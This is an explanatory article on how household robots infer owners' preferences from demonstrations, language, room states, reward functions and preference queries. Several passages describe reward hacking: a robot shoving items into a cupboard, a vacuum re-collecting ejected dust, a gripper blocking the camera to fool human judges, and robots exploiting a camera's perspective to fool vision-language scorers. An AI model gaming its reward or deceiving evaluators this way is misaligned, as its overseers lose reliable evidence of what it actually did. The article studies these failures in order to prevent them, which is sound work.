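Before the second step, a language model can remove features that people are unlikely to care about, such as the distance to an apple. This reduces the number of questions, but it would also remove a feature that matters to someone with an unusual preference the model failed to predict.

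In simulation, the researchers started with 10 demonstrations and added as many as five more. ASQ generally recovered the person's reward function faster than asking about features at random. The benefit was smaller when the neglected feature was height above the table, because movements that did well on the other features often did well on height too.

Merker and colleagues also tested the explanations with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand. Each person gave demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot's current attempt, and after hearing which feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best available movements. Demonstrations given after the explanation raised the result by 0.021, while those from the other two conditions lowered it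 by 0.018 and 0.016.

The improvement was small and depended on the weighting in step 4. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the result worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. So the study supports using explanation and weighting together, but doesn't show that naming the feature is enough on its own.

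People didn't find the explanations less tiring. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred the robot's attempt and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who liked seeing the attempt found it easier to fix a specific movement than to start again. The researchers had told everyone which four objectives mattered, and the robot always named the right feature. At home, it would sometimes ask Ana about something she doesn't care about.

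Researchers have also combined demonstrations with questions that ask people to choose between options, and have used people's gaze during a demonstration as a clue to what they were paying attention to.

### Explaining the difference between two demonstrations

Peng and colleagues' method, PLGA, uses a language model to suggest why a person behaved differently in two similar situations. In one demonstration, a person steered a four-legged Spot robot straight to a bin, past a shirt on the floor. In another, the person steered it around a drill on the floor. The instruction to throw away a can doesn't explain the detour.

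PLGA prompts GPT-4 with the instruction, a description of both scenes and the fact that the behaviour changed, to get a list of possible preferences with a probability for each. If "avoid electronics" is clearly the most probable, PLGA uses it to decide which objects matter and trains the policy on a simplified picture of only those objects. Peng and colleagues report that Spot then avoided a laptop it had not seen in training, but they give no success rate for the robot. Most of its failures came from software that detected an object but couldn't describe it well.

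If no explanation stands out, PLGA asks the person. It measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, using their entropy,

*H = −Σ p log p*

and asks when *H* reaches 1.0. Three explanations at one third each, as on Ana's shelf, would trigger a question. With probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, the robot would go ahead with the first.

In nine simulated scenarios, PLGA tended to do better than cloning and than a similar method that used only the instruction, and the advantage was statistically significant in four. These scenarios used widely shared preferences, such as keeping away from a hot stove. A language model's general knowledge helps more with these than with personal ones, such as Ana's favourite food.

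Peng and colleagues asked 12 people to describe their personal preferences in a sentence, and compared this with having them edit a list of relevant objects and features. People found that the sentence took less effort and was much less frustrating. Policies trained with their answers also did better than those that relied on the model's best guess. The researchers scored the policies in simulation against the lists the same people had made, so the result shows that a sentence can replace the list. The study didn't test whether people would be happy with the robot at home.

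Hwang and colleagues use a related comparison to interpret vague instructions. If a person says "Stay away" while guiding the arm around a laptop, their software compares the demonstration with the shortest path and uses GPT-5 to suggest what the person meant. The suggestions included the intended instruction 76.4% of the time.

A second language model, GPT-4o, then marks which parts of the scene's description are relevant. During training, the software alters the other parts and penalises the reward function if its output changes. This worked better than deleting those parts, because the language model sometimes marked them wrongly and a deletion can't be undone. In simulation, a method that used the instruction without this step needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

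The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences on a real robot arm. The gap between the movements chosen with their learned reward and the best available movements was 44.8% smaller than with the simpler method. Two experts gave the demonstrations, and the preferences involved only a mug, a table, a laptop and a person. A cluttered kitchen would give the language model many more explanations to choose from.

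### Stating the preference before planning

Putting the preference into words can also help when the robot has only seen demonstrations. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with PbP, a simulated benchmark of 290 preferences. Of these, 75 concern single actions, such as how thickly to slice something, 135 concern placement and handling, and 80 concern the order of steps. The robot sees three unlabeled demonstrations, then gets an incomplete instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a new room.

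The researchers compared three ways of planning. The model either went straight from the demonstrations to a plan, first wrote down the preference it had inferred, or received the correct preference from the researchers. They measured error by counting the steps they would have to add, remove or replace to correct the model's plan. Correct plans averaged 15.8 steps for placement and handling, and 35.9 for order.

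| Model and input | Preference | Straight to a plan | Preference written first | Correct preference given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, video | Placement and handling | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, video | Order | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |
| GPT-5.5, written record | Placement and handling | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5, written record | Order | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |

Writing the preference first cut the error by about half or more. Much of this improvement came from prompting the model to consider the person's preference at all, since the error also fell when the model did so without writing the preference down. Ana can also read a written preference, such as "wash fruit before cutting it", and correct it before the robot starts.

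When told the correct preference, both models planned placement and handling almost perfectly, so their main difficulty with those was working out what the person wanted. They still struggled with long plans when the preference was about the order of steps, even when they were told the preference.

Gemini-3.1-Pro named the correct preference in 57.7% of cases from video. GPT-5.5 named it in 85.3% from an exact written record of the objects and actions, which a home robot wouldn't have. Models using video also had more trouble recognizing a preference in a different room. Gemini-3.1-Pro identified 68.2% of preferences about order when the room stayed the same and 52.1% when it changed. On the project's website, Xu and colleagues suggest that models using video rely heavily on the layout of the scene and may be learning about the room instead of the preference.

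Demonstrations helped GPT-5.5 most with the order in which people like to clean and cook. It named 78.0% of order preferences after seeing demonstrations, but only 18.7% without them. For placement and handling preferences, the figures were 92.5% and 82.0%. Many of the placement preferences must therefore be fairly easy to guess, which makes them a poor test of whether a robot could learn about Tom's painted mug. Order preferences are much harder to guess, so they are more worth showing.

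PbP covers planning in simulation, and the researchers choose which demonstrations the model sees. A robot at home would also have to find the relevant demonstrations among months of recordings and then carry out the plan.

### When showing is the right choice

Teaching by demonstration is already a selling point. Flourish Robots says that owners can teach its $3,555 robot, Flourish 1, a chore in 30 minutes using a phone and an app. Preorders for the first 50 opened on 29 September 2026, with deliveries due to start in December. Digital Trends notes that the company didn't explain in its announcement how many demonstrations a chore needs or how the robot copes with later changes, such as shoes left in a different place. The 30 minutes is a company claim until someone tests it independently, and it would cover only one chore in a household's routine.

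Showing works best for preferences that are easier to demonstrate than to describe. Ana may struggle to explain how she tilts the pan while folding an omelette, but she can guide the robot's arm through it. Showing is also a good way to teach the order of steps. She should repeat the demonstration with the pan and plate in different places and include an ordinary version for comparison. She should also choose examples that help the robot distinguish between likely explanations for what she does, as the teapot does on her shelf.

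Demonstration works less well for prohibitions and exceptions. Tom could put his painted mug in the sink every morning for a week, and the robot might conclude that all mugs go there, or that anything from the left side of the table does. A spoken instruction is clearer, and if Tom also wants the robot to handle the mug gently, he can show it how.

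## Writing the goal as a reward function

With a hand-written reward function, a developer states the owner's aim directly instead of leaving the robot to infer it from demonstrations. Tom might then adjust the function with sliders in an app. But "tidy" is hard to write as a formula, and a capable robot may find ways to score well that neither Tom nor the developer had in mind.

### Scoring a tidy study

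Here is a constructed example with invented numbers. Ten objects are lying around Tom's study. The developer gives the robot 1 point for each object it puts away and subtracts 0.01 points per second so that it doesn't dawdle. Taking an object to its proper place takes 30 seconds, so sorting all ten scores

*10 × 1 − 300 × 0.01 = 7*

Pushing an object into the nearest cupboard takes only 8 seconds, so doing that with all ten scores

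*10 × 1 − 80 × 0.01 = 9.2*

The robot therefore stuffs the objects into the cupboard. The developer adds 0.5 points for each object that ends up in the right container, which is never that cupboard, and sorting now scores highest, with 12 points. But one of the ten objects is a mug that Tom left on his desk because he was about to refill it. Putting it away earns 1.5 points and loses 0.3 for the time it takes, so the robot puts the mug away too.

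Next, the developer subtracts 2 points for moving anything on the desk, which holds only one of the ten objects, the mug. This works until Tom uses his slider to ask for a quicker robot, which raises the time penalty to 0.025 points per second.

| Formula | Sort all ten | Sort nine, leave the mug | Push all ten | Push nine, leave the mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per object, −0.01 per second | 7 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.28 |
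| Plus 0.5 for the right container | 12 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 8.28 |
| Plus −2 for moving anything on the desk | 10 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 8.28 |
| The same, with −0.025 per second | 5.5 | 6.75 | 6 | 7.2 |

A different behavior earns the highest reward under each version of the formula. Under the last version, the robot handles the mug as its owner prefers but shoves everything else into the cupboard.

Stuffing the cupboard is an example of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the written reward function in a way its author did not want. Taking the mug is a slightly different failure, a side effect of something the author left out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a textbook case of reward hacking, in which a vacuum cleaner ejects its dust so that it can collect it again. A tidying robot could do the same if it earned a point each time it put something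 away. If it took 16 seconds to take a toy out and push it back in, the robot would gain 0.84 points each time and could repeat this until its battery ran out.

Fashae and colleagues block this trick by letting their planner place each object exactly once. Other tricks are harder to foresee. In 2017, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reported a real case involving a reward that software had learned from people's judgements. A robot learning to grasp objects put its gripper between the camera and the object, which fooled the people judging it.

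### What the formula leaves out

A reward function adds up features that the robot can measure, and the person writing it can easily forget one. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a hypothetical robot waiter that earns 1 point per dish served, and more for faster service. The robot might track dirt onto the furniture, knock over the wine while rushing, or split one dish into several smaller ones to earn more points. People forget to mention clean furniture because their furniture is usually clean.

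Even a careful formula can have gaps like this. Fashae and colleagues' score for habit compares how often the owner uses an object with how easy its place is to reach. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, the object loses points in proportion to

*(frequency of use − ease of reach)²*

An everyday mug at the back of a high cupboard rightly loses points. But so does a first-aid kit on an open shelf, because people rarely use it. The planner's other scores might outweigh this penalty, but none of them directly measures how urgently someone might need an object.

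The owner may also know which features matter but not how much. Tom can say that he prefers a sorted study to a fast job, but he probably can't say whether sorting one object is worth 50 seconds or 100. In the constructed example, the robot switches from sorting to stuffing once the time penalty passes about 0.023 points per second. Tom would have no reason to expect that moving a slider slightly could change the robot's behavior so suddenly.

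Exceptions add terms to the reward function, and each term tends to need its own exceptions. The penalty that protects the mug would also protect an apple core on the desk. If the developer exempts rubbish, the robot has to tell a used envelope that is rubbish from one that someone has kept for the phone number on the back.

The robot's sensors can't detect some outcomes. A camera can't smell a damp dishcloth or taste an omelette, so the developer has to score something visible instead. The robot may then improve what it can see but worsen what the owner cares about, for example by folding the dishcloth neatly while it is still wet.

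What counts as tidy also depends on what the owner is doing. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes one task to tidy a room and another to get someone's things ready for an outing. In an example of the outing task, a water bottle and a glasses case belong in an open bag. A robot rewarded for an empty floor and full cupboards would unpack the bag. The benchmark supplies a written household memory that lists where things belong, so the robot doesn't have to infer this from a general idea of tidiness.

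### Treating the formula as evidence

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes hand-written reward functions as stand-ins for goals that nobody can observe directly. It suggests repairing them with human feedback, since learning one from scratch takes many costly comparisons. *Inverse reward design*, a method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, instead changes how the robot interprets the reward function. The robot treats it as a clue to what its designer wanted, taking into account where the designer expected to use it.

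Let *v* be the weights that the developer wrote and *w* the weights the developer really had in mind. Let φ(*v*) be the average feature totals, such as objects put away and seconds spent, when a robot follows *v* in the developer's test home. The method assumes that developers tend to write formulas that work well where they test them:

*P(v | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ(v))*

The number β expresses how good the developer is at writing rewards. With Bayes' rule, the robot can turn this around and calculate how probable each intended reward is, given the one it received:

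*P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ(v)) / Z(w)*

Here *P(w)* is the probability of *w* before the robot saw the formula. *Z(w)* is the sum of exp(*β · w·φ(v′)*) over every formula *v′* the developer could have written. Dividing by *Z(w)* stops an intended reward from looking probable just because it gives high scores to everything.

Suppose the developer tested the second version of Tom's formula in a flat where nobody had left anything out on purpose. The robot considers two possible intentions. Under A, it should put everything away. Under B, it should do the same, but it loses 2 points for moving something a person is still using. Everything the robot could have done in the test flat scores the same under A as under B, so the formula is equally good evidence for both. If the robot gave each intention a 50% probability beforehand, it should still do so afterwards.

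In Tom's study, removing the mug is worth 1.2 points under A and −0.8 under B. A robot that went by the average, 0.2, would still take the mug. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot plans for the worst case instead, so it compares −0.8 with the 0 points for leaving the mug, and leaves it. If the test flat had contained a half-finished drink and the developer had still written a formula that cleared it away, B would have been less probable.

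Calculating *Z(w)* exactly is usually impossible, because the robot would have to plan its behaviour under every possible formula. One approximation reduces the problem to inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what it would have done in the test home, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations from a person, and infers a reward from them.

The researchers tested this on simulated grid maps called Lavaland. The written reward told a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also had 5% lava, which the written reward didn't mention. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through the lava, while one using inverse reward design and worst-case planning mostly avoided it. The second approach also worked when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. All the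 methods did much worse when the reward relied on software that sorted the terrain into known types, because the software sometimes labelled lava as the target. A home robot could similarly mislabel an object it has never seen.

These tests simulated the designer too, so they show how the method handles a missing feature but not how people write rewards. The method also needs a candidate reward close to the true one. If no candidate distinguishes a mug in use from an abandoned one, the robot can't protect Tom's mug.

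Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that worst-case planning makes a robot avoid unfamiliar good things along with unfamiliar bad ones. Tom's robot might refuse to touch a pizza box because testing hadn't included one. The researchers expected that using the robot's uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions would work better.

More test homes would also help. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each environment and treats these rewards as evidence about one underlying goal. The method reduced the designers' work and produced better behaviour. A developer could write one simple formula for a study and another for a playroom, without finding weights that suit both. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the intended reward can come from a different set of formulas than the written one, so the developer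 can write a simple formula while the robot considers more complicated ones.

### Reading preferences from the state of a room

A home contains evidence about its owner's preferences before the owner says anything. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a vase stands intact in a busy hallway, the people who live there have probably been walking around it. A robot can infer that it should do the same, even if nobody has mentioned the vase.

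Their algorithm, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), applies inverse reinforcement learning without a demonstration. It sees only the room as the robot finds it, *s₀*, and considers every sequence of actions τ that could have led there:

*p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)*

The sum covers all the pasts that end in *s₀*, and θ is the set of weights in the person's reward function. For each θ, the algorithm estimates how a person with those weights would probably have behaved. It then adjusts θ to make the observed state of the room, *s₀*, as probable as possible.

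The strength of the evidence depends on how easily the room could have ended up that way by accident. Suppose Ana has five teacups, all on the top shelf of three, and the robot starts with a 10% probability that she wants them there. Someone who didn't care would put each cup on the top shelf a third of the time, and someone who did would manage it 90% of the time. The probability that Ana cares rises to

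*(0.1 × 0.9⁵) / (0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9 × (1/3)⁵) ≈ 94%*

Tom's mug is a much weaker clue because leaving a mug behind takes no effort, unlike arranging five cups. If someone who didn't care would leave a mug on the desk half the time, finding it there raises the probability that Tom wants it there from 10% to only about 17%. These numbers are invented, but RLSP uses the same reasoning.

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with three alternatives in small grid worlds. One robot followed only the written reward. Another also lost reward for any change to the features of the room, and a third also lost reward for changes that made other states harder to reach.

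| Test | Written reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk around a vase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples without an instruction to | No | No | No | Yes |
| Change the train's battery, as the reward asks | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Change the battery without a reward for it | No | No | No | Yes |
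| Walk around a vase far from the person's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot penalised for any change broke the train to stop it moving. RLSP ignored the train's position, which didn't help explain the person's behaviour, but learned that the train should stay intact. It also inferred that the person wanted apples picked, because someone must have put the apples in the basket.

RLSP failed with the distant vase because the person would hardly ever have passed it, so finding it intact revealed little about their preferences. When the algorithm wasn't given the person's starting position, it included routes that passed the vase, and the robot then avoided breaking it. A household robot could learn more from the things people handle every day than from an ornament in the spare room.

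Several assumptions make the method hard to use in a real house. The researchers gave the algorithm a hand-written list of features and a complete model of how the world works. The algorithm also has to assume how long the person has been acting. It learns little from the room if that time is too short, and if it is too long, two apples in a basket look like evidence that the person hardly cares for apples. Even then, the algorithm tends to learn what not to break, which may be more useful to a household robot than learning what the person likes.

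The inferred reward can also conflict with the owner's request. If toys are all over the floor, the robot may infer that the family likes them there, even though Tom has just asked it to tidy up. Shah and colleagues add the two rewards together, with a weight on the written one that they tuned for each method. Tom would have to choose that weight himself, and it is again a number he can't state. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it might be better to ask the person about conflicts.

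*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of these assumptions. Its method learns its own features and trains neural networks to step backwards from the present to a likely past. It compares those pasts with what a person following its current guess at the reward function would have done, then changes the guess to reduce the difference. In a physics simulator, it could sometimes reproduce a skill, such as a two-legged runner balancing on its front leg, from a single state. That state included the speed of each joint, and a photograph of a kitchen wouldn't record how fast things were moving.

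Lindner and colleagues also concede that a robot can't infer how clean an owner wants a room from its current mess if he has been too busy to tidy. A robot that arrives in a busy household would therefore learn more from how the cupboards are arranged than from the mess on the floor. More recent household systems, according to *EgoAsk* (2026), use past arrangements as well as the present one, which should make it easier to distinguish the owner's habits from a temporary mess.

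### Letting a model do the scoring

Many of these methods date from before software could judge a video. A developer in 2026 could use a vision-language model, which takes images and text, to rate how well the robot has tidied up, or have a language model write the reward code. ROSETTA, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, generates such code from people's free-form comments. Developers may therefore no longer need to write "tidy" as a formula themselves.

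*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model scored the robot's progress in each recording from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these scores with ones that people had checked. No model did well on every kind of task. This matters because robots learned better from more accurate scores in three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83.

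Lee and colleagues also trained two models. Recordings of failures are scarce, so they created some by pairing successful videos with the wrong instructions or cutting the videos short. The models came first and fourth in the comparison. A real robot learned better from the larger model's scores than from those of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as from scores given by people. The study dates from January 2026, and newer models may well score more accurately.

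This kind of accuracy wouldn't solve Tom's problem, though. Like the BEHAVIOR scores, a perfect judge of "clear the table" would give full marks for putting his painted mug in the dishwasher. Unlike a formula, a good model might infer that hot water damages hand-painted mugs, but it couldn't infer that he was about to refill the one on his desk. Developers could perhaps adapt Lee and colleagues' method by pairing the same video with "clear the table, but leave the painted mug" and marking it as a failure, although Tom would still have to tell them about the mug.

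In their July 2026 survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that generated reward code can calculate its score exactly as designed and still reward the wrong behaviour when the variables available to it leave out something important. Automatic simulator labels have the same gap, and instructions in words often omit the physical details. A goal image can supply some of those details, but it shows only one arrangement in one room.

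The survey also finds more general weaknesses in models that score progress:

- They can miss small changes, such as an unstable grip, because they look at only a few frames or use broad stages.
- Many learn from recordings in which later moments count as closer to completion, so they expect steady progress. A robot that pauses to look for the right drawer may seem to be getting nowhere.
- Large models are too slow to consult at every movement.
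- They have little memory. Picking up the second of five toys looks almost the same as picking up the fourth.

Zhang and colleagues add that a robot's improvement under a learned reward doesn't prove that the reward measures progress faithfully, because the robot may have improved for other reasons or exploited a weakness in the reward. *Investigating Reward Hacking When Using Vision-Language Models as Reward Models (VLM-RMs)*, a Stanford student project by Fronsdal, Sun and Quake, found that a robot could exploit the camera's perspective to earn a high score, much as OpenAI's gripper had. Randomly changing the camera angle prevented this, but the students expected other loopholes to be easy to find. A household robot could exploit perspective in the same way, because it usually judges its work through its own cameras and controls where they point.

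### Where a written rule works well

A written rule works best when the robot can directly measure the relevant quantity, such as grip force or pan temperature, and the limit doesn't depend on taste. Zhang and colleagues note that coded rewards are also fairly easy to read and change, so an engineer can check a limit before the robot enters anyone's home.

Such rules should be hard limits, not penalties that the robot can trade against other points. Suppose a broken glass costs 5 points, and hurrying saves 15 seconds but raises the chance of a breakage by 2 percentage points. At 0.01 points per second, hurrying gains 0.15 points and loses 0.10 on average, so the robot hurries. If it clears glasses 300 times a year, Tom loses about six extra glasses. A maximum speed near glass removes the choice. The planner then looks for the highest reward among the movements that stay within every limit:

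*maximise R(τ), subject to force ≤ F, temperature ≤ H and speed near glass ≤ S*

Fashae and colleagues' planner already enforces some requirements separately from the score. Objects must rest on a valid surface and must not overlap, even if the owner would like the arrangement. Explicit limits are also useful when a language model writes the rest of the reward. In *Physics-Blind Reward Hacking*, another Stanford student project, Yuan and Huang found that repeated refinement improved generated rewards. They still advise developers to include safety goals explicitly and not to assume that a robot is safe because it completes its task.

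Breakage is harder to limit than force or heat, because the robot may not detect a crack in time to stop. The developer has to limit the likely causes of breakage instead, such as grip force, speed and the height the robot releases objects from. These limits depend on the object, because a grip gentle enough for a wine glass won't open a jar. Tom should be able to make them stricter for his painted mug, but not raise them above the levels the manufacturer has tested.

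## Asking the owner to choose

Tom had trouble setting the slider because he couldn't say whether sorting one object is worth 50 seconds or 100. He could more easily watch two videos, one of the robot tidying carefully and one of it tidying fast, and pick the one he prefers. A *preference query* is a request to the owner for a choice like this, or for a rule in words. One choice usually gives the robot less information than a demonstration, but Tom can make it without steering the robot or choosing a number.

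### How an answer changes the robot's beliefs

Robots that learn from choices usually repeat five steps:

1. Generate several ways of doing the chore.
2. Show the owner two of them.
3. Record which one she picks.
4. Raise the probability of the reward functions that make her choice likely, and lower the rest.
5. Use the new probabilities to pick the next question, or stop.

The fourth step needs a model of how people choose. Most researchers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If option A has reward *R(A)* and option B has reward *R(B)*, the probability that the owner picks A is

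*P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))*

This is the formula that inverse reinforcement learning uses for demonstrations, cut down to two options. Only the difference between the rewards matters. When they are equal, the owner picks each option half the time. The robot then updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule, where *w* is a candidate reward function:

*P(w | she picked A) ∝ P(she picks A | w) · P(w)*

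Ana's demonstrations with the coffee cup left it unclear whether she minds the cup passing close to her laptop. Suppose the robot considers two equally likely hypotheses: she wants it to go around the laptop, or she wants the shortest route. It shows her a video of each route. Either way, the route she prefers is worth 2 units more than the other, so she would pick it 88% of the time.

If Ana picks the detour, the probability that she wants detours rises from 50% to 88%. A second matching answer raises it to 98%. If her second answer contradicts the first, the probability returns to 50%.

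The robot can also work out how much a question is likely to teach it before asking. The expected information is

*I = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)*

where *H* is entropy, measured here in bits. The first term is how uncertain the robot is about what Ana will pick. The second is how uncertain it would still be if it knew her preference, because people don't always pick the option they like better. In this example the terms are 1 and 0.53, so the first question is worth about 0.47 bits. A question that settled the matter completely would be worth 1 bit.

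The value falls quickly when the options are more alike:

| Difference in reward | Ana picks the route she prefers | Belief after two matching answers | Value of the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 88% | 98% | 0.47 bits |
| 0.5 units | 62% | 73% | 0.04 bits |

With the smaller difference, the robot would need four matching answers in a row to be 88% sure.

These figures depend on Ana answering as she would if the cup were really passing her laptop. She may be less careful when answering on her phone from the sofa. Researchers can allow for this by multiplying the rewards in the formula by a number β, which is lower when choices are less reliable. A β of 0.25 would reduce the 2-unit difference to 0.5 units, so the same question would be worth a tenth as much.

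Lowering β helps with careless answers but not with misleading ones. If slow videos bore Ana, she may keep picking the fast route on her phone, then regret it when the robot takes that route in her kitchen. Asking her more of these questions would only make the robot surer of the wrong answer. It would be better to ask when the cup and the laptop are in front of her. Videos also don't work for some questions, such as how she likes an omelette to taste.

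### Avoiding options that look alike

Early systems often asked questions that people couldn't answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. If the speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the robot may ask whether the owner prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would rule out half the range, but nobody could see the difference.

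The robot in this example uses *volume removal*, a popular method at the time, which looks for the question expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the owner two identical videos gets the best possible score under this method. The method worked in practice only because the software usually missed that solution and returned a more useful question.

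Choosing questions by expected information avoids the problem. A pair of identical videos scores zero, because Ana would choose between them at random whatever her preferences. The best questions have answers that the robot can't predict but the owner can easily give.

Fifteen people tried the methods in two simulations, one of driving and one of tossing objects into baskets, and 12 people tried them on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which was which. The participants found the questions chosen by expected information easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

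Another remedy is to let people answer "about equal". In the version that Bıyık and colleagues used for simulated people, someone comparing two options 0.5 units apart would give that answer 44% of the time and pick the option they like less 18% of the time, down from 38% when they have to choose.

Before the questions began, participants ranked the features of the task, such as speed, to help them answer consistently. The ranking may have shaped their preferences as well as revealed them. Ana may never have thought about how close a cup passes to her laptop, but after ten questions about it she may decide that she cares, and the robot would have learned a preference that its questions created. One check is to ask again a few weeks later, in different words, and trust the first answers less if the new ones differ.

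#### Knowing when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues also give each question a penalty, based on factors such as the time it takes to answer. The robot stops when no remaining question is worth more than its penalty. Suppose each question about Ana's laptop has a penalty of 0.1 bits. The first question is worth 0.47 bits and the second 0.21, so the robot asks both. If her answers match, a third question would be worth only 0.04 bits, so the robot stops. If they conflict, a third would be worth 0.47 bits, so the robot asks it.

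The rule is optimal for a robot that picks questions by how much information they provide, but it requires a number, in bits, for the burden of being asked a question. Tom can't state that number any more than he can put a value on a sorted object. A manufacturer would probably have to set it, and lower it for owners who don't mind being asked.

### Combining demonstrations with choices

A robot that knows nothing about its owner's preferences may need the owner to make dozens of choices before it learns even a simple reward function. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, reduced the number by asking for a demonstration first. Their method, DemPref, predates language models that could suggest what an owner might want, but the paper explains well why demonstrations and choices complement each other.

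The task was to move a robot arm's gripper to a target while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. People steered the arm with a keyboard, and many found it hard. In a demonstration shown by Stanford AI Lab, even someone with a lot of experience controlling robots didn't get the arm all the way to the target.

Robots that learned only from such demonstrations sometimes failed to learn what people wanted. Stanford University's *Stanford Researchers Teach Robots What Humans Want* (2019) describes one that "simply pointed straight up" after people had taught it for 30 minutes. Palan and colleagues found that in several cases the learned reward function gave too much weight to avoiding the block. In one of the test layouts, the block stood closer to the robot than it had during training, so the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the target.

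DemPref first applies inverse reinforcement learning to the demonstration to roughly estimate how much weight the person gives to features such as height and distance from the block. The robot then asks the person to choose between two movements at a time, and updates the weights after each answer. A fuller version shows the person's demonstration next to two new movements and asks for a ranking of all three. The favourite takes the demonstration's place in the next question, so there is always at least one reasonable option.

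In simulation, one demonstration and 10 choices did as well as 30 choices alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with an arm. Three demonstrations were not always better than one. In the arm task, three slowed learning because they were poor and made the robot too confident in the wrong weights.

Fifteen people then trained a real Fetch robot in two ways, without the ranking step. One system learned from five demonstrations, and DemPref learned from one demonstration and 15 choices. The researchers picked these amounts because both had taught a simulated robot about equally well. Participants watched the results in a different layout from the one used for training. Significantly more of them thought the DemPref robot did the task better, and significantly more would use DemPref again (p = 0.0201 for both). According to Stanford University, about 80% preferred the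 DemPref robot's behaviour.

But people didn't rate DemPref as easier to use. The software took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and one participant had trouble understanding the purpose of the questions. With 15 participants and one short task, the study is decent evidence that choices can make up for a poor demonstration, but it can't show how long an owner would be willing to keep answering.

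*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) later proved that, under its assumptions, it is most efficient to start with demonstrations and then move to choices. A robot in 2026 can already reach for things, so Ana could skip the part about the target. She might show it once how she carries a cup, then answer two or three questions about speed and distance.

### Asking questions in words

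Comparing videos suits preferences about movement. For preferences about where things go, a question such as "Should all the fruit go on the same shelf?" is quicker. But a robot can't list every rule an owner might have.

Wang, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *APRICOT*, used language models to write both the possible rules and the questions. Their robot puts shopping away in a fridge after watching the owner do it twice:

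1. GPT-4 proposes five rules that fit both demonstrations, and each starts with a probability of 20%.
2. The software makes a plan for the new shopping under each rule.
3. For every pair of rules, a language model writes two yes-or-no questions that could tell them apart, 20 in all.
4. Another model predicts how an owner with each rule would answer each question.
5. The robot asks the question with the highest expected information, updates the probabilities and repeats.

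The robot stops asking questions once one plan is good enough across the rules that are still likely. For each rule, the software calculates the plan's loss, which is how far its share of correctly placed objects falls below that of the best available plan. It then averages the losses, weighted by the rules' probabilities, and the robot stops if the average is 0.07 or less. If a plan is perfect under four of the five rules but misplaces half the objects under the fifth, which has a probability of 0.2, the average loss is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the robot asks a question.

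The robot therefore doesn't need to know the owner's rule if every likely rule leads to the same plan. On Ana's shelf, where three rules fitted her placements, it could keep putting away small mugs without asking. It would need to ask only when it had to put away the teapot.

Wang and colleagues tested the questions on 100 invented cases, with a language model playing the owner. APRICOT found a rule as good as the true one in 58% of cases, asking 2.15 questions on average. A system that asked no questions did so in 35% of cases. A language model that ran the whole conversation did so in 39%, and APRICOT asked 72% fewer questions than that model.

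Asking too many questions lowered accuracy for complicated rules, such as ones with exceptions, because the models sometimes gave or predicted a wrong answer. These mistakes caused about 36% of the failures. Another 26% happened because the true rule wasn't among the five candidates, which choosing different questions can't fix. Some of the rest came from disagreements about categories, such as whether a tomato is a fruit. A real owner would answer questions about her own rule more accurately than the model did, but she would also get tired, and she might categorize some objects differently too.

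In tests with a real robot and fridge, the paper lists the robot as finding the correct rule in six of nine scenarios, although its stated average of 0.56 corresponds to five. In two of the three listed failures, the robot asked no questions, so it was confident in the wrong rule. In the third, it asked five questions and still got the rule wrong.

#### Fitting the preference into the fridge

An owner's rule may also be impossible to follow exactly. In one scenario, APRICOT planned to put a pineapple and a red pepper on the left of the bottom shelf, where only one would fit. The planner checks each position against a 3D model of the fridge and sends the language model a list of the objects that would collide. The language model then moved the pepper to the right of the top shelf, which the owner's rule also allowed.

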